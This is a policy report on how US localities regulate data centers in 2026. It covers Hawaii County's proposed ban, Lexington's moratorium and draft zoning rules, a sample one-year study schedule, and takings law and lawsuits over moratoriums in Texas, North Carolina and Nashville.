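### The neighborhood's position since the summer

Espino gave the clearest recent statement of the neighborhood's position in August, when he spoke to Denver7 on behalf of the Globeville Elyria-Swansea Coalition. In Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*, he called the delay in setting up the group "really shameful". He wanted strict regulation of new and existing data centers, and he asked the group to make recommendations about the building already there. He also said some neighbors feared that the process would relieve political pressure, ignore that building and produce advice the city could disregard.

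The city is spending $400,000 on the process and has promised at least seven places for community members. The coalition submitted a list of names, but Espino objected that the mayor's office and council members would still choose who served. On October 7, the mayor and council announced a group of 26 residents and experts (Booth and Lenz, 2026, *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium*). News coverage since then doesn't show whether the coalition accepts the group's membership or whether the group will consider the existing building.

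## Banning large data centers before any are proposed: Hawaii's Big Island

Bill 170 would make clear in Hawaii County's zoning code that large data centers aren't a permitted use. The county covers the whole Big Island. The bill could prevent the kind of classification Denver used when it approved CoreSite's first building as "wholesale trade or storage", a use the city's code allowed by right. Hawaii has no hyperscale data centers, and nobody has asked the county for permission to build one. The bill was before the county's planning commissions in October 2026, and it isn't clear whether the council has passed it since.

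### What Bill 170 would prohibit

The county's code bars any use it doesn't list. It doesn't list data centers, but it allows "data processing facilities" in districts that mix industry and commerce. Harriman-Pote's *Hawaiʻi County moves to block data centers* (2026) describes these facilities as places that store digital records on a mainframe, a large central computer. A developer could argue that a data center is the modern equivalent. In those districts, the developer would then only need to apply, according to Cozloff's *Big Island Wants To Ban Big Data Centers* (2026).

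Council member Heather Kimball introduced the bill to prevent that argument. It amends the old definition and adds a new one for data centers, according to the Windward Planning Commission's *Agenda* (2026). Under the July text, a data center is a "facility used for the industrial-scale operation of computer systems and associated equipment" that handles digital data and needs more supporting infrastructure than an office, business or public institution typically would. The definition has no threshold in megawatts, floor area or gallons of water.

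Strictly speaking, the bill adds no new prohibition. Its purpose clause, quoted in Big Island Video News' *Data Centers On Hawaiʻi County Council Agenda This Week* (2026), treats data centers as already illegal because the county code doesn't list them. Alachua County, Florida, interprets its code in much the same way. Hawaii County has more reason to make the ban explicit, because its code already lists a use that sounds like a data center.

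The University of Hawaii at Hilo could keep its campus data center, because the bill exempts data centers that serve public institutions. The phone company Hawaiian Telcom could keep running its data center in Kawaihae, on the island's northwest coast. The bill's final text should specify whether the company could expand it, because zoning law often lets an existing use continue but restricts its growth.

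Cozloff reports that a developer could still apply for a special use permit as an exception to the ban, which makes the ban closer to a very strict approval process. If this is the special permit in Hawaii's land-use law, a planning commission can grant it for an unusual but reasonable use on agricultural or rural land. The state Land Use Commission must also approve any site larger than 15 acres.

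### What has happened to the bill

A council committee held the first hearing on July 7. Many people testified against allowing data centers on the island, and the committee sent the bill to the planning commissions, according to Big Island Video News' *Hawaiʻi County Council Forwards Data Center Bill To Planning Commissions* (2026). Kimball said she was open to a more specific definition, but not one so narrow that it missed a future project.

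The Windward commission, which covers the east side of the island, discussed the bill on September 3 and October 1. The Leeward commission, which covers the west side, was due to take it up next. Residents and officials still disagreed about how to define a large data center and whether such projects were a threat. Council members were still working on the wording in late November, according to Harriman-Pote's *Hawaiʻi County lawmakers work to make data center ban airtight* (2026).

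On December 2 the council passed six of eight bills due for final votes and postponed the other two, on sewer rates and affordable housing, according to Big Island Now's *Hawai‘i County Council wraps up some bills, delays others* (2026). Bill 170 could have been one of the six only if it had already passed a first reading. Four new council members take office on December 7, and the next meeting is on December 16. The ban is best treated as a proposal until the council's records confirm a final vote.

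### Why an island is different

Hawaii County can keep a data center's demand off its residents' grid by refusing the project, because the Big Island's grid isn't connected to any other, including those of the other Hawaiian islands, and the county's zoning covers the whole island. A mainland town that turns away a data center usually does little for its residents' electricity bills, because the developer can build in another town on the same grid.

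A data center's demand could be very large for the island's small grid. The island's electricity use peaks at around 190 MW. The 75 MW data center from the earlier sections would draw 60 MW on average, nearly a third of that peak. It would use 526,000 MWh a year, raising the island's total consumption by roughly half. A 200 MW data center could need more power than the rest of the island.

A customer of this size is unlikely to lower other customers' bills, because the utility would probably have to add power plants to serve it. If the data center then closed, the utility would have few other customers to share the cost of those plants and no neighboring grid to sell the surplus power to.

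High electricity prices also make the island an unlikely location. Households in Hawaii pay more than twice the national average for electricity. Every extra 10 cents per kWh would cost the 75 MW data center about $53 million a year. A developer could avoid these prices by building its own power supply, as SpaceXAI did near Memphis, but Hawaii has no natural gas fields or pipeline from the mainland.

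Water availability depends heavily on the site. Hilo, on the windward coast, gets more than 100 inches of rain a year, while Kawaihae gets about 10. With cooling towers, the 75 MW data center would withdraw about 1.1 million gallons on its peak day. The island's total rainfall is a poor guide to whether one local water system could supply that much.

At the July hearing, council member Michelle Galimba said that what a data center requires is "just not appropriate" for the island's resources. Developers appear to have shown little interest so far. Planning Director Jeff Darrow told the council there had been inquiries about the process but no formal requests.

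### The case for acting early

The main advantage of an early ban is that no applicant has a vested right yet. If a developer on the Big Island won approval for a data center as a "data processing facility", the county could be in Denver's position.

Officials can also write rules without fighting over one person's land. In Harford County, Maryland, Bill Vasilakopoulos, the owner of the Mountain Branch Golf Course, planned to allow a data center on the property. While the county council was considering a ban, he asked for more time to speak "as the target of this legislation", according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2026). The council voted unanimously to treat the ban as emergency legislation. A landowner like him has a strong reason to sue and can point to the timing as evidence that the council wrote the law to stop one project, an argument that nobody on the Big Island can easily make.

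Acting early also leaves time for slow procedures. Maui County's council voted 9–0 on November 25 to send a draft moratorium to its three planning commissions, according to Maui Now's *Maui County Council refers two-year data center moratorium bill to planning commissions* (2026). The sponsor, Keani Rawlins-Fernandez, said no data center projects were proposed in the county. Council members lengthened the pause from one year to two after Tamara Paltin pointed out that the permanent standards would also have to go through all three commissions.

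Maui's draft exempts any complete application filed before the moratorium takes effect, so a developer could still file while the commissions deliberate. The months of review are fairly safe while no developer is ready to apply, but would be much riskier if one were.

### The case against

Opponents of the ban can reasonably say the county has no local evidence of harm, and the state has only begun to study the issue. In April the legislature adopted a resolution asking the Hawaii State Energy Office to convene a working group on large data centers' effects on utilities, ratepayers and natural resources, according to LegiScan's *Hawaii Subject*. The county could wait for the group's findings.

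This objection is weaker for electricity than for other harms. The county can compare a project's demand with the size of its grid without a local case study. But it would need to know the equipment and the site to judge noise, and the cooling design to judge water use. Those uncertainties are at least as good a reason to require studies from an applicant as to impose a ban.

D'Attaray's *Hawaii's Big Island Tackles Data Centers and Definitions* (2026) reports that some people have a more practical worry, that the ban could exclude vital small facilities. "Industrial-scale" is a vague test. A private hospital group or a phone company might need a small building with backup generators and dedicated cooling, which is arguably more infrastructure than an ordinary office has. The exemption for public institutions wouldn't clearly help either.

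Servpac's *The future of Data Centers and AI in Hawaii* argues that local data centers save energy because they replace hundreds of inefficient server rooms. Servpac runs a data center in Hawaii, so it has an interest in the outcome. The argument is plausible for a shared data center that serves island businesses, but it doesn't apply to a hyperscale campus whose customers are mostly elsewhere.

The ban might also discourage investment, but this effect is hard to measure because developers who rule out the island before contacting anyone leave no record. The effect is probably small for hyperscale projects, which high power prices already deter. It could be larger for companies that want a modest site and can't tell whether the ban's definition covers it.

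Some critics of the industry don't want a blanket refusal either. *AI Data Centers Are The New Plantations Unless We Build Them Differently* (Fox, Hester and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can support livelihoods and culture if island communities have a real say in how companies build and govern it. A ban with no exceptions would rule out community-run projects as well as speculative ones.

A county ban may also fail to cover some projects. On Maui, the US Space Force is building a nearly $100 million lab and data center in Kihei to work with seven proposed telescopes near the summit of Haleakala (Nolan, 2026, *Construction Of Military Data Center On Maui Alarms Residents*). The project received exemptions from the county's usual oversight, and the military won't say how much water it will use (Nolan, 2026, *How Much Water Will The Future Maui Data Center Use?*).

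### A ban, a five-year pause or a short one

The choice between a ban and a moratorium matters a lot in a place where no one has applied to build a data center, but *Local Interventions*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, puts both in the same category.

| | Permanent ban | Five-year pause | Short study pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it ends | The council or voters must repeal it | It expires, unless the council ends it sooner | It expires within months, unless the council extends it |
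| Main legal risk | Some states don't let a local government exclude a lawful use entirely | It may exceed a state time limit, or look like a ban without a ban's procedure | Errors in procedure, or weak findings |
| Cost if no project comes | Small facilities lost to a vague definition | The same, plus an old code that may stay unrevised | Staff time and the cost of the study |

A ban can be repealed, but someone has to request the repeal in public. On the Big Island, a repeal would presumably follow the same route as Bill 170, through a committee, both planning commissions and the full council. By late November, that process had taken nearly five months from the bill's first hearing. A voter-approved ban like Monterey Park's is harder to undo, because in California generally only another public vote can repeal it.

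Lochbuie's five-year moratorium is the longest in Colorado, according to News From The States. The town's mayor justified it by citing the state's strained water supply. Because the moratorium has an end date, a future board doesn't have to campaign for repeal. But the water supply, cooling technology and most of the board could change within five years, and the pause would continue unless the board voted to end it. If it expired with the old code still in place, the town would only have delayed data centers.

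The length also creates legal risk. In *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of Pitkin County* (2007), Colorado's supreme court upheld a county's power to impose a ten-month moratorium while it planned. Five years is six times as long, and Lochbuie would find it harder to show that it needs the whole period for planning. Owners may also claim compensation for a taking, and a longer delay generally strengthens their case.

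A permanent ban can be legally safer than a long moratorium. California cities can keep a moratorium under section 65858 for at most two years, but they can permanently remove a use from their zoning codes if they follow the normal procedure. Pennsylvania courts, however, generally expect each municipality to allow every lawful use somewhere, and Michigan's zoning law bars a total exclusion where there is a demonstrated need for the use. In Florida, Hillsborough County is drafting a ban on large data centers that would take effect only in October 2027, when a state law expires, according to Alspach's *Hillsborough County to draft large-scale data center ban* (2026). The law is presumably SB 180, which voids more restrictive local rules until then.

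Any ban also needs reasons beyond dislike of the industry. Andrew Bockis, a permitting lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules* that controls should rest on logical reasons that would also apply to other industries. Hawaii County could meet that test more easily with a limit on any new user that would take a large share of the island's power than with a ban on data centers alone.

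A short pause is the easiest to reverse and probably the easiest to defend, but it suits a government that will actually write rules. Cleveland city officials chose one even though the city has no stand-alone hyperscale data centers. Short pauses are often extended, as in Larimer County, where one that began at 30 days lasted almost seven months, according to *Colorado Moratoria*. Studying the issue during a pause also costs money, even if no developer ever appears. Denver is spending $400,000 on its process, which would be hard to justify in a small county with only a few inquiries.

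Some places combine the approaches. Boulder County's *DC-26-0003* describes a temporary moratorium that gives staff time to define data centers while commissioners consider prohibiting them. Oldham County, Kentucky, paused applications until it has regulations, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). An open-ended pause avoids a gap between the old code and the new one, but it gives officials no deadline. Howard County, Maryland, set its moratorium to end on November 2, 2027, or when the county adopts new zoning rules, CBS News reported.

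A permanent definition makes more sense for the Big Island than a pause. The code already bars unlisted uses, so the county mainly needs to remove an ambiguity, which would still be there when a pause expired. The definition should include a size threshold in megawatts. Montgomery County, Maryland, set its threshold for a large data center at 25 MW across a facility or group of facilities, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about 13% of the Big Island's peak demand, so a lower threshold would be easy to justify. The council could keep the special permit for projects above the threshold and schedule a review of the number once the state's working group reports.

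## Using the pause to write permanent rules: Lexington

Lexington, Kentucky, paused data centers in June 2026 and expected to have new zoning rules by the end of October. Planners produced a draft in under two months, but the council extended the pause by a year and changed its approach. The council also removed data centers from the allowed uses in six types of zone, so Lexington is less exposed than most cities if its permanent rules are late.

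### The June moratorium and the July draft

Lexington and Fayette County share one government, which zones the whole county. In early June, the Dallas company DartPoints announced that it had bought a former data center of the printer maker Lexmark. The building had about 81,000 square feet of data center space and already had the right zoning. DartPoints planned to expand it for cloud and AI computing. Council member Liz Sheehan said in WEKU's *Lexington enacts moratorium on data center development* (2026) that members "found out when the public found out."

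On June 9 the council suspended its rules and unanimously passed Sheehan's moratorium the day she introduced it. The moratorium stopped the government from processing rezonings for data centers, reviewing their development plans or issuing any permit needed to operate one, according to lexingtonky.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County* (2026). The permit ban is broad enough to cover a renovation of the Lexmark building, if the work needs a permit. The pause ran for 144 days, through October 31.

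A second resolution directed the Planning Commission to draft permanent rules. Some of the work had already begun, because consultants planning the city's Blue Sky industrial park had recommended that Lexington define data centers and set standards for them. The existing code covered only "computer and data processing centers", which planners had treated much like offices.

LEX 18's *Lexington planners recommend approval of new data center zoning rules* describes the staff draft, which banned data centers above 50,000 square feet everywhere. Smaller ones could be built with a conditional use permit in two zones, one for warehouses and one for light industry. A business could have a server room without extra review if the room took up no more than 2,500 square feet or 10% of the main use, whichever was greater.

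The commission had 60 days to respond. On July 30, after hours of public comment, it tightened the draft.

| Rule | Staff draft | Planning Commission's version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum floor area | 50,000 square feet | 40,000 square feet |
| Maximum power | None | 25 MW |
| Distance from homes, schools and health care | 1,000 feet | 1,500 feet |
| Noise | Developer submits a plan | 30 decibels over 24 hours |
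| Cooling | Developer submits a water conservation plan | No evaporative cooling |
| Closure | None | Decommissioning plan |

Several commissioners said they were rushed. "The council gave us two things to do in 60 days," Frank Penn said of data centers and solar power in Snyder (2026), *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers*. The commission's Zoning Committee had recommended postponing the draft, and many residents also asked the city to slow down.

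DartPoints' attorney told the commission that the company would only renovate the existing building and wasn't planning a hyperscale data center (Czar, 2026, *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington*). But the company's original long-term plan was for 50 MW, twice the proposed cap (Snyder, 2026, *Lexington council to hold another public hearing on data centers amid moratorium*). The existing building is also twice the proposed maximum size. Because the data center is an existing use, the new rules would probably limit its expansion more than its current operations.

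### Why Lexington needed another year

The commission spent 51 days on its recommendation. The council, which was on summer recess until August, held its own hearing 68 days later, on October 6. Residents filled the chamber and an overflow area, and only 25 days of the pause remained. The short deadline hurt the quality of the draft, but the schedule after July contributed at least as much to the extension.

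On October 8 the council suspended its rules again to hold a second reading and voted 11–0 to extend the moratorium through October 31, 2027. The vote came three weeks before the existing moratorium was due to expire, so there was no gap between the two periods.

The council unanimously passed two ordinances on October 22 (Czar, 2026, *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027*). The first removed data centers as a primary use in six zoning categories. In the second, the council asked the Planning Commission to create a separate category for them. The city is therefore redesigning its rules instead of finishing the July draft, which would have put small data centers in two existing zones.

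The first ordinance could matter more than the extension. The City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026) explains that the code prohibits any use a zone doesn't list. If the moratorium ended before the new rules were ready, a developer still couldn't build a data center by right in those six categories. In Denver, the old code would apply again. This protection is useful because Lexington's pause will total nearly 17 months, and Kentucky's moratorium statute allows only 12.

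A separate zone would also change who decides whether a data center can be built. In Kentucky, an appointed board of adjustment rules on conditional use permits, but the elected council votes on zone changes. If Lexington creates the zone without putting it on the map, every developer will have to ask the council to rezone a site. If it maps the zone in advance, developers and neighbors will know where data centers can go, but the council will have less say over each project.

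The commission may face the same deadline again. Under Lexington's procedure, it has 60 days to make a recommendation after the council initiates an amendment. If the October 22 vote started that period, the recommendation is due around December 21, even though the moratorium has another ten months to run.

### A one-year schedule

Other cities planned their study periods differently. The City of Charlotte (2026) divided its 150 days into 75 for research and 75 for considering changes. The second half had to include public engagement, a hearing and a council vote. The council later scheduled an October hearing on an extension, which suggests that the timetable was too tight. Knoxville's mayor proposed a full year so that planners could work with the city's experts on law, sustainability and inspections. The mayor also wanted to coordinate with the county, which had asked the same planners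 for recommendations (City of Knoxville, *Mayor Seeks Unified Approach on Data Centers*).

The schedule below assumes a planning commission with a 60-day limit, like Lexington's. For a pause that starts in November, month 12 is October.

| Month | Work | What the public should be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appoint a project lead and a staff group; start an inventory of sites; send questions to the electric and water utilities | A timetable and a list of questions |
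| 2 | Hire outside experts; measure background noise near likely sites | Contracts and any conflicts of interest |
| 3 | Finish the inventory; hold a hearing before drafting | A map of sites and the utilities' answers |
| 4 | Choose definitions and size limits; test them on real and hypothetical projects | A report on the options |
| 5 | Write the first draft; have the city attorney check it against state law | A draft ordinance |
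| 6 | Take comments from residents, developers, hospitals and other businesses | The comments and a progress report |
| 7 | Revise the draft and formally start the zoning amendment | A revised draft with the changes marked |
| 8 | Hold the planning commission's hearing and vote | The commission's recommendation |
| 9 | Review the recommendation in a council committee; publish notice | Final text for the council hearing |
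| 10 | Hold the council's hearing and first reading | Proposed amendments |
| 11 | Take the final vote | The adopted ordinance |
| 12 | Leave time for a veto, a failed vote or a delayed effective date | Rules in force before the pause ends |

The formal amendment starts in month 7 because the commission's 60 days begin then. Lexington started the 60 days on the first day of its moratorium, so its commission had to do the research and hold its hearing in the same two months.

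A site inventory should cover existing buildings as well as vacant land. Staff can look for old computer centers, large warehouses and closed factories with a big grid connection, then check which ones the code would let a developer convert. Such a list would probably have included the Lexmark building, and the council could have considered its zoning before DartPoints bought it.

Requests to the utilities should go out first because the answers may take months. Staff need to know how much power and water the utilities can supply to each area on its busiest day, and what an expansion would cost. An outside noise engineer or water specialist can help with figures staff can't check, but the city should ask whether the expert also works for data center companies.

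The Urban Institute, a research organization, has published a checklist for this work, *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026). It covers what to ask, whom to involve and which tools governments have. The checklist also applies before a data center breaks ground, so staff can use it again when they review an application. Some advocacy groups go beyond helping governments set conditions; the AI Now Institute's guide, for example, also includes a ban as an option.

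It helps to hear from both residents and companies before the draft is final. Columbus, Ohio, held its first hearing before anyone had proposed a law. No data center companies or industry experts attended a later meeting on three proposed laws, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026). City officials had met with the industry separately. A council that does this could publish notes from those meetings so that residents know what the companies asked for.

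### Choosing the permanent rules

**Size limits.** Limits on floor area and power should be consistent with each other, and Lexington's July numbers probably weren't. A building at the 40,000-square-foot limit would hold about 4 MW at the density of CoreSite's Denver campus, or about 21 MW at Port Washington's. The 25 MW cap would therefore have little effect, because a building would reach the floor area limit first. A draft from the City of Little Rock instead classifies a project as hyperscale if it exceeds either 250,000 square feet or 50 MW, or if it has more than one main building on a single parcel. The building limit makes it harder to divide a large project into small ones.

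A small increase in a setback can rule out a lot of land. A 1,000-foot setback around a single point, such as a house, excludes about 72 acres, and a 1,500-foot setback excludes about 162. In a built-up county, the circles around homes, schools and clinics may cover nearly every industrial site, so staff should map the result before the council votes. The ordinance also needs to specify whether the setback is measured from the data center building, its equipment or the property line.

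**Noise limits** have to be measurable. The commission's 30 decibels would sound about a quarter as loud as the 50 decibels North Tonawanda allows at night. Many city neighborhoods are already louder than 30 decibels, so an inspector might record a violation even when the data center's fans are off. And if the figure is a 24-hour average, a short, loud generator test could still comply. A limit based on the background noise measured in month 2, with a separate limit for low-pitched sound, would be easier to enforce.

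**Water rules.** Minneapolis plans to make data centers report their expected energy and water use. These forecasts help officials decide on applications, but officials also need yearly reports of actual use, including the peak day, to check the forecasts. Lexington's draft went further and prohibited evaporative cooling. Based on the earlier comparison of cooling systems, the ban could increase a 25 MW data center's electricity use by roughly 11,000 to 18,000 MWh a year, as much as 1,100 to 1,700 homes use.

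State law might not allow a cooling requirement. The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* (2026) says Minnesota cities can't set their own rules for building components or systems because the state building code controls them.

**Conditional approval** works best if the ordinance lists the standards in advance, so that applicants know what to submit and officials can cite a standard when they refuse. A draft for Mercer County, Kentucky, would require developers to sign a performance or community benefit agreement as part of a rezoning application. It would also require an environmental assessment by an outside professional, with updates every six months during construction and every year afterward. The county could use the updates to compare a developer's promises with what happened.

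**Limits on non-disclosure agreements.** Developers sometimes ask officials to keep a project's owner or its power and water needs secret. A council can bar its members and staff from signing such agreements, or require a developer to disclose those facts when it files an application. A narrow exception for security plans and genuine trade secrets would be reasonable. Neither rule would have warned Lexington about the Lexmark sale, because the buyer and seller didn't need the city's approval.

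**Decommissioning funds.** A decommissioning plan says how the owner will remove equipment, fuel and possibly the building after the data center closes. The plan is worth little if the owner has gone bankrupt. A city can instead require a bond or a letter of credit, which pays for the work if the owner doesn't. The amount needs regular updates. If removal costs $5 million today and costs rise 3% a year, it will cost about $9 million in 20 years, and the original bond would cover only 55%.

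None of these rules keeps grid costs off household bills, as a large-load tariff is meant to do. Some councils try to reduce demand on the grid through zoning. In Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, the planning commission proposed requiring on-site clean energy for data centers above 5 MW, according to Grady Newsource's *Concerned resident speaks at Athens-Clarke County Planning Commission*. A council considering that rule should ask whether a typical site has room for enough solar panels or other equipment.

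### Whether an extension means progress or delay

A government can more easily justify an extension if it can show what it has finished and what remains. On the schedule above, it would have a site map and utility data by month 3, and a draft by month 5 or 6. If officials ask for more time without any of these, they are probably making little progress on the permanent rules. Repeated postponements without a new date are another bad sign.

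Lexington's record is better than that. The city has published a draft, held two rounds of hearings and changed its code. But in its November update, it says only that officials "will continue to explore changes" during the moratorium. A timetable for the new zone would make it much easier to tell by spring whether the city is using the extra year well.

Waiting for the state can also slow the work. In August, an advisory committee in Hayes Township, Michigan, decided not to rush because many state bills on data centers were unresolved. Waiting makes sense if a state law might override the local one. But Hayes Township's *Data Center Advisory Committee 8-5-26 Meeting Summary* (2026) says the committee was looking for requirements that would "cripple any potential development proposed." A committee with that goal isn't really deciding how to regulate data centers, and a developer could quote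 the summary in court.

Minneapolis did write its rules, but too late for them to survive a political dispute. On November 12 the council narrowly voted to require its own approval for every new data center, which supporters of a ban had accepted as a second choice, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance because last-minute changes made it "a de facto ban", according to Fitzgerald (2026), *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*.

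On November 20 the council failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed to override the mayor's veto. The city had spent the six-month moratorium preparing restrictions, but the moratorium ended with no new rules in place (McBride, 2026, *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*). The council sent a new ordinance to the planning commission the same day. The commission will hold a hearing on December 14, and the council expects to consider the ordinance on December 17. Voting two months earlier, or briefly extending the moratorium before the vote, would have left the council time to negotiate with the mayor.

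Logan County, Colorado, which has finished the process, avoided such a gap by adopting its regulations before it lifted its moratorium.

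## Defending a moratorium against lawsuits and higher governments

A moratorium is unlikely to violate the US Constitution just because it keeps an owner from building a data center for a few months. The bigger risks come from state law, which may not give the local government the power to pass a moratorium or may exempt the project the moratorium was meant to stop. In 2026, Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium 23 days after passing it, and a North Carolina judge ruled for a developer against Chatham County. Nashville, which faced mainly constitutional claims, got most of a developer's federal suit dismissed. These are only three cases, and most of the other suits are undecided.

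### When a pause is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can also be a taking if it restricts an owner severely enough. The leading case on moratoriums is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because runoff from developed land fed algae. A regional agency stopped virtually all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. It missed its deadlines and passed a second moratorium, so the halt lasted 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984. Owners of vacant lots sued, arguing that any rule denying an owner all economic use of land is a taking, however briefly it applies.

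The court rejected that argument 6–3. The owners relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which requires compensation when a rule permanently wipes out a property's value. The majority said courts must consider the whole property, over time as well as area, and that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. It also worried that if compensation were automatic, ordinary permit delays could require it, officials might rush their planning to avoid paying, and owners would have a reason to build before the new plan was ready.

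Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that barring owners from using their land for years leaves them in the same position as if the government had leased it, which the government would have to pay for. He counted almost six years without construction, including the time after the moratoriums ended when a court order blocked building. The ban in *Lucas*, which the Supreme Court had treated as permanent, lasted less than two years.

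The decision protects moratoriums less than its result suggests. The owners had dropped the argument that the halt was a taking under the court's usual case-by-case test. The court declined to consider a claim about "rolling" moratoriums, so a city that keeps extending a pause can't assume the decision covers it. The majority said a moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it accepted the lower court's finding that 32 months was reasonable in this case.

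Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh three main factors, and no single one decides the case.

| Factor | Data center pause that is easier to defend | Data center pause that is harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact on the owner | Lasts months and leaves other uses, such as farming or warehouses | Lasts years, or costs the developer its place in line for power |
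| Interference with reasonable, investment-backed expectations | The developer has no approvals and knew the rules might change | Officials told the developer in writing that it could build |
| Character of the government's action | Covers every similar project while officials write rules | Targets one applicant, or continues after the planning work has stopped |

A short delay usually has a modest economic impact. If investors expect an 8% annual return, a one-year delay reduces a site's present value to a data center developer by about 7%, a 32-month delay by 19% and a five-year delay, like Lochbuie's, by 32%. This assumes that the developer can still build on the same terms afterward.

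Data center developers may have a better argument about expectations than the Tahoe owners did. The trial court in that case found that people typically held a lot for 25 years before building a house, so a 32-month halt disrupted few plans. A data center developer may have only weeks to meet a utility's deadline.

### Hill County's lack of power

Hill County, south of Fort Worth, passed what appears to be the first countywide data center moratorium in Texas on May 12, 2026. It also covered power generation and large battery projects, and it applied only outside city limits, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The Lakelander (2026) reported that County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the county's governing board, called the commissioners court, cast the deciding vote in a 3–2 decision. Commissioner Scotty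 Hawkins also wanted to stop data centers but voted no because he didn't think the moratorium was legal.

Texas cities can zone land, but counties typically can't block development, as The Texas Tribune (2026) noted. A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, and courts resolve reasonable doubts about those powers against the county. In 2023, the state attorney general concluded that Franklin County couldn't pass a moratorium on solar projects. That opinion doesn't bind courts, but it gave counties reason to doubt that they could pass one on data centers.

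RCM Hill, a company planning a 1,235 MW data center, sued in federal court on May 27. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) quotes a letter in which Brassell confirmed that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. According to the complaint, Brassell said "it's illegal" at the meeting, then voted for the moratorium. Asked whether different wording would help, County Attorney David Holmes replied that commissioners could revise it however they wanted, but he didn't believe they had the authority.

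Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more optimistic. He told The Texas Tribune that counties' authority was unclear because Texas had no good test case, but that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a plan to study risks. Those features help against a takings claim, but they don't give a county any power the state hasn't granted.

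RCM's takings claim was weaker. It had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land the county appraised at about $7,100 as farmland. On those figures, a ban on data centers would remove about 93% of the land's value. The Supreme Court said in *Tahoe-Sierra* that even a 95% loss wouldn't trigger the automatic takings rule from *Lucas*. RCM argued that its contracts would be worth less than nothing because it would be paying far more than the farmland was worth. It had spent nearly $1 million on the project and claimed over $100 million in liabilities and damages.

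The company's stronger argument was about timing. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was preparing to study large new electricity users together in a one-time process called Batch Zero. To stay in it, RCM had to confirm by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or needed none, and then post a $61.75 million deposit by July 24. RCM said missing Batch Zero would set the project back roughly two years, so a one-year moratorium could have caused a two-year delay.

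The county repealed the moratorium on June 4, about five weeks before the first deadline. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) describes the repeal as a response to the suit and says the county adopted new approval procedures instead. If those procedures require discretionary approval, RCM could raise some of the same objections.

Repealing a moratorium doesn't necessarily end a lawsuit over it, because a government can still owe compensation for the period when a taking was in effect. A developer's lawsuit over a Texas county's moratorium was still active after the repeal, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*, and news coverage doesn't show how the case ended.

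Arauz Peña reported in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (2026) that developers' legal challenges were making it hard for communities to slow construction. Hood County's commissioners rejected a moratorium and instead defended the county's ordinary review powers. Two developers sued, saying the county had automatically approved their concept plan. On July 21 a judge dismissed the case and barred them from refiling it in the same form, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The ruling lets the county keep reviewing the projects but doesn't give it a general power to refuse data centers.

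### Other lawsuits filed in 2026

| Place | Plaintiff | Main claims | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham County, North Carolina | ECO TIP West | A one-year moratorium broke state law and blocked an exempt project | Judge ruled for the developer |
| Nashville, Tennessee | DC BLOX | The moratorium targeted one company | Mostly dismissed in October; the company could refile |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty | A one-year moratorium unlawfully stopped an application | No known ruling |
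| DeKalb County, Georgia | A company that owns land there | The county approved a data center, then passed a moratorium | No known ruling |
| Hawkins County, Tennessee | ExoticRidge | A ban on data centers and crypto mining is arbitrary | No known ruling |
| Trenton, Ohio | Prologis | A voter-approved size limit can't apply to a permitted project | Undecided |

The Chatham case is the clearest loss for a local government. The county passed its moratorium on February 11, and ECO TIP West sued in state court over a planned 750 MW project on land zoned for heavy industry. In its *Complaint* (2026), the company accuses the county of giving in to community pressure and refusing to recognize the project as exempt. The company said it had already invested $11 million and had vested rights (North State Journal, *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*, 2026). It also argued that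 the county had violated the state's moratorium statute (Dixon, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes the ruling both as an exemption for the developer and as a rejection of the moratorium. An exemption alone would leave the moratorium in force for other projects in the county, so it is worth reading the order before citing the case.

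Nashville's council unanimously passed a moratorium on July 21 lasting until December 1, and it adopted permanent data center rules at the same meeting. Residents had objected for months to DC BLOX's plan to build a data center next to the Nashville Zoo. The company sued on August 11, calling the moratorium a "targeted attack", according to Nashville Scene. DC BLOX said the city had acted hastily after news of the project came out and had violated the company's right to equal protection (Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026)).

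A federal judge largely dismissed DC BLOX's lawsuit against Metro over its data center moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*), partly because the company had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge also refused to block the moratorium while the case continued, but gave the company 21 days to try again (Byrom, 2026, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*). The decision is therefore weak evidence that a court would approve a moratorium prompted by a single project.

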